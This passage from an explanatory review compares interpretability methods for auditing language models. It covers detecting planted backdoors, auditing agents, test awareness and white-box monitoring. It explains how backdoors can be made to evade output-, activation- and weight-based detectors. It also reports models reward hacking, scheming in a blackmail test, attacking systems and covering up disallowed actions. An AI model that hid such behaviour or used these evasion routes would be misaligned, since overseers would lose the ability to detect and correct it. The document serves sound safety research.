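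Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests, and a negative view of one person. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave twelve settings.

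The paper compares three methods. Diff Mining looks for tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised on ordinary text. ADL decodes the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models. The paper's own method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the directions that the difference writes most strongly into the residual stream, and decodes them with a lens. Each method's score was the rank it gave to a word naming the behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that keeps bringing up whales. This score is good for comparing methods, but a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for and would have to spot it in the lists of tokens the methods produce.

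Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put such a word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and was the best method, or tied for best, in 10. But on the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining, which uses only the models' outputs, did as well as any other method, so a lens adds little when a backdoor leaves a trace in ordinary output.

For the harder versions, the researchers removed that trace during fine-tuning by penalizing any departure from the original model on prompts without the trigger. The target word fell far down the lists from Diff Mining and ADL, while the weight method was mostly unaffected. This directly supports the worry about narrow training. The output and activation methods had succeeded largely by detecting the planted concept in text where it had no role.

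The weight method can fail too. Reordering an MLP's hidden units, along with their connecting weights, does not change the model's behaviour, but subtracting the original weights then compares unrelated units, so the difference no longer isolates what the fine-tuning added. Training only the layers that read from the residual stream also hides the backdoor, because it writes few new directions into the stream. ADL and Diff Mining still work in both cases. But no method withstands both this kind of evasion and the kind that defeats ADL and Diff Mining, so an auditor who expects a competent adversary should use at least two methods.

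The study's controls are its most useful part for judging lenses. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. As far as they know, earlier work on comparing models had no such controls. Two apparent successes turned out to be false alarms. In one, words of refusal had looked like a sign of the harmful-compliance backdoor. In the other, a method for finding triggers ranked the true trigger first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked the same token just as high in the control. Fine-tuning had taught both models to recognize the trigger, but only the backdoored model behaved badly in response. An auditor who finds a possible trigger this way therefore still has to try it in a prompt and check how the model responds.

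### Benchmarks and auditing agents

Many lens variants have appeared since the J-lens. In *the logit lens zoo*, a blog post explaining many of them, mischief (2026) points readers to WorkspaceBench, a 2026 benchmark for lenses meant to read the concepts a model is working with. mischief especially recommends its list of desiderata as a guide to the tasks a lens should do well on.

A benchmark can also use the intermediate value in an arithmetic or two-hop problem as its known answer, which makes it possible to test a lens on an ordinary model without narrow training to plant hidden content. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J++-lens surfaces such values more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens on all their tests taken together, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their method also filters out spurious tokens after the reading,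 which should reduce false alarms from words that appear whatever the prompt, but probably not from words that fit the prompt and play no part in the computation.

In such tests, researchers already know what hidden content to look for. An auditor has to find something unexpected in a long transcript, so researchers also test lenses by giving them to auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model on their own.

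Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model introduced by Marks and colleagues. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences, found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with the baseline tools. Unlike agents in earlier work, they could succeed without the training data that caused the misalignment, and the NLA hadn't been trained on that data either. Testing agents without the data is more realistic, because outside auditors seldom have a model's training data. It also prevents agents from finding the answer in the data and hardly using the lens.

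Gurnee and colleagues compared agents equipped with the J-lens, sparse autoencoders or NLAs. According to Nanda's summary, the J-lens was moderately better than the sparse autoencoders and comparable to the NLAs in some settings, which is a good result for the tool that is easiest to train and takes the least compute to run. But it did much worse on two tasks, one involving a model that unexpectedly switched languages and the other involving reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

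Nanda isn't sure whether the cause was the lens, the way the agents used it, or the labels. Among other things, he suggests that single tokens express reward hacking poorly, because a word like "reward" is ambiguous. That seems plausible, and it implies that the success with the biased reward models may have depended on prior knowledge. People who already knew the answer found "reward" informative, but an agent without that knowledge has to work out whether the word refers to a gift, a training signal or a plan to cheat.

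Something similar may apply to language switching. In the NLA work, the explanation was that the model took the user for a native speaker of another language. A one-sentence description can include this reason, whereas a list of tokens might contain only "Russian", which would show the agent what the model is about to do but not why.

The labels are a problem because, in some of the case studies, the supposedly correct answers relied on NLAs. Whenever the NLA was wrong, the answer key would contain the same mistake, which would give an agent with the NLA an advantage. Nanda finds the answers plausible but isn't confident in them, and notes that the researchers also raise this issue. For language switching, the researchers later found the faulty training examples, so a wrong label is a less likely explanation there.

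### Readings with no answer to check against

Some of the most interesting readings come from models without deliberately planted content. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 reads internet search results, and the J-lens shows it treating them as a prompt injection (instructions to a model placed in material it will read). A researcher can inspect the search results but has no record of how the model interpreted them.

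Nanda was very impressed by this case because he wouldn't have guessed from the transcript that the model suspected an injection. He would like an automated search for such readings, and suspects that giving a language model the top ten J-lens tokens from every layer and position would be enough. With 14 layers and a transcript of 1,000 tokens, that comes to 140,000 tokens, enough that a fitting word could appear by chance. Running the same search on transcripts with harmless results would show how often "injection" turns up anyway. One could also remove the suspicious passage and see whether the word disappears.

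Whether a model thinks it is being tested is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. Instead, they varied how likely the model was to suspect a test. Their NLAs mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on conversations with real users, and less often when the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can identify awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

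The results are consistent with that. But both comparisons change the text as well as the model's likely beliefs. An NLA would give the same pattern if it recovered the text from the activation and described how artificial it looked, even if the model had drawn no conclusion. One could test between these explanations by having another language model rate how test-like each transcript is, then checking whether the NLA still predicts the model's behaviour among transcripts with the same rating.

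Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and NLAs tend to agree about test awareness. How much evidence this agreement adds depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives a positive reading in 80% of cases where awareness exists and in 20% of cases where it doesn't. One positive reading then multiplies the odds of awareness by 4. If the methods' errors are independent, two positive readings multiply the odds by 16. If the methods are right and wrong on exactly the same transcripts, the factor stays at 4.

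The J-lens and an NLA are probably only partly independent of each other. The J-lens uses the model's own unembedding, and an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the same model, so an activation that happened to lie close to the direction for "fake" could make both output "fake". Nanda expects the two to be correlated for this reason, though he thinks their agreement is still some evidence for each. A classifier trained on activations from a different set of transcripts, without using any token's direction, would be a more independent check.

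Ablating "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail test doesn't settle the question either, since it may have changed the responses just by keeping the model from writing those words. Nanda thinks that deleting them from the output vocabulary might also have made the model mention tests much less often. This objection applies only to the ablation. If the J-lens reading showed test awareness during an evaluation in which the model had said nothing about it, Nanda would raise his probability that the model was aware "by a moderate amount".

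### Suggesting an explanation and confirming it

Nanda trusts the J-lens more to generate hypotheses than to validate them, so he would run it early in an investigation, when a model has done something strange and nobody knows why, and treat a suggestive readout as some evidence. He doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given case, but he thinks basically no existing interpretability technique does better. He considers it worth replicating for audits of Google's Gemini models. He expects it to miss more of the important concepts than sparse autoencoders do, but to produce less clutter.

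The developers make somewhat stronger claims. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens "a natural tool for model safety auditing" because it can show strategic deliberation ("leverage", "manipulation") and reactions like "panic" that don't appear in a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also present generating hypotheses as a main use of NLAs, but they go further and claim that NLAs can identify when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so.

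Anthropic now wants to use interpretability for more than suggesting ideas. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks compute and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Part of this work is investigating misbehaviour, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Another part is white-box monitoring, which inspects activations to catch problems as they happen. The work is urgent because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

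Nanda had anticipated this argument and regards lenses as a backup for when written reasoning stops being enough. He also warns that if developers train models heavily to reason in vectors instead of text, the vectors may drift away from the directions that correspond to words, and lenses that translate into language could stop working.

A lens also has to be much more accurate for monitoring than for investigation. An investigator can tolerate ten wrong leads for every right one, because each can be tested by changing the prompt or the activation. A monitor has to sort conversations in bulk. Suppose it checked a million conversations, 100 of which contained a real problem. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with 90 correct ones. Whether a lens can do better depends on its false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, which a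 test made up entirely of planted secrets can't measure.
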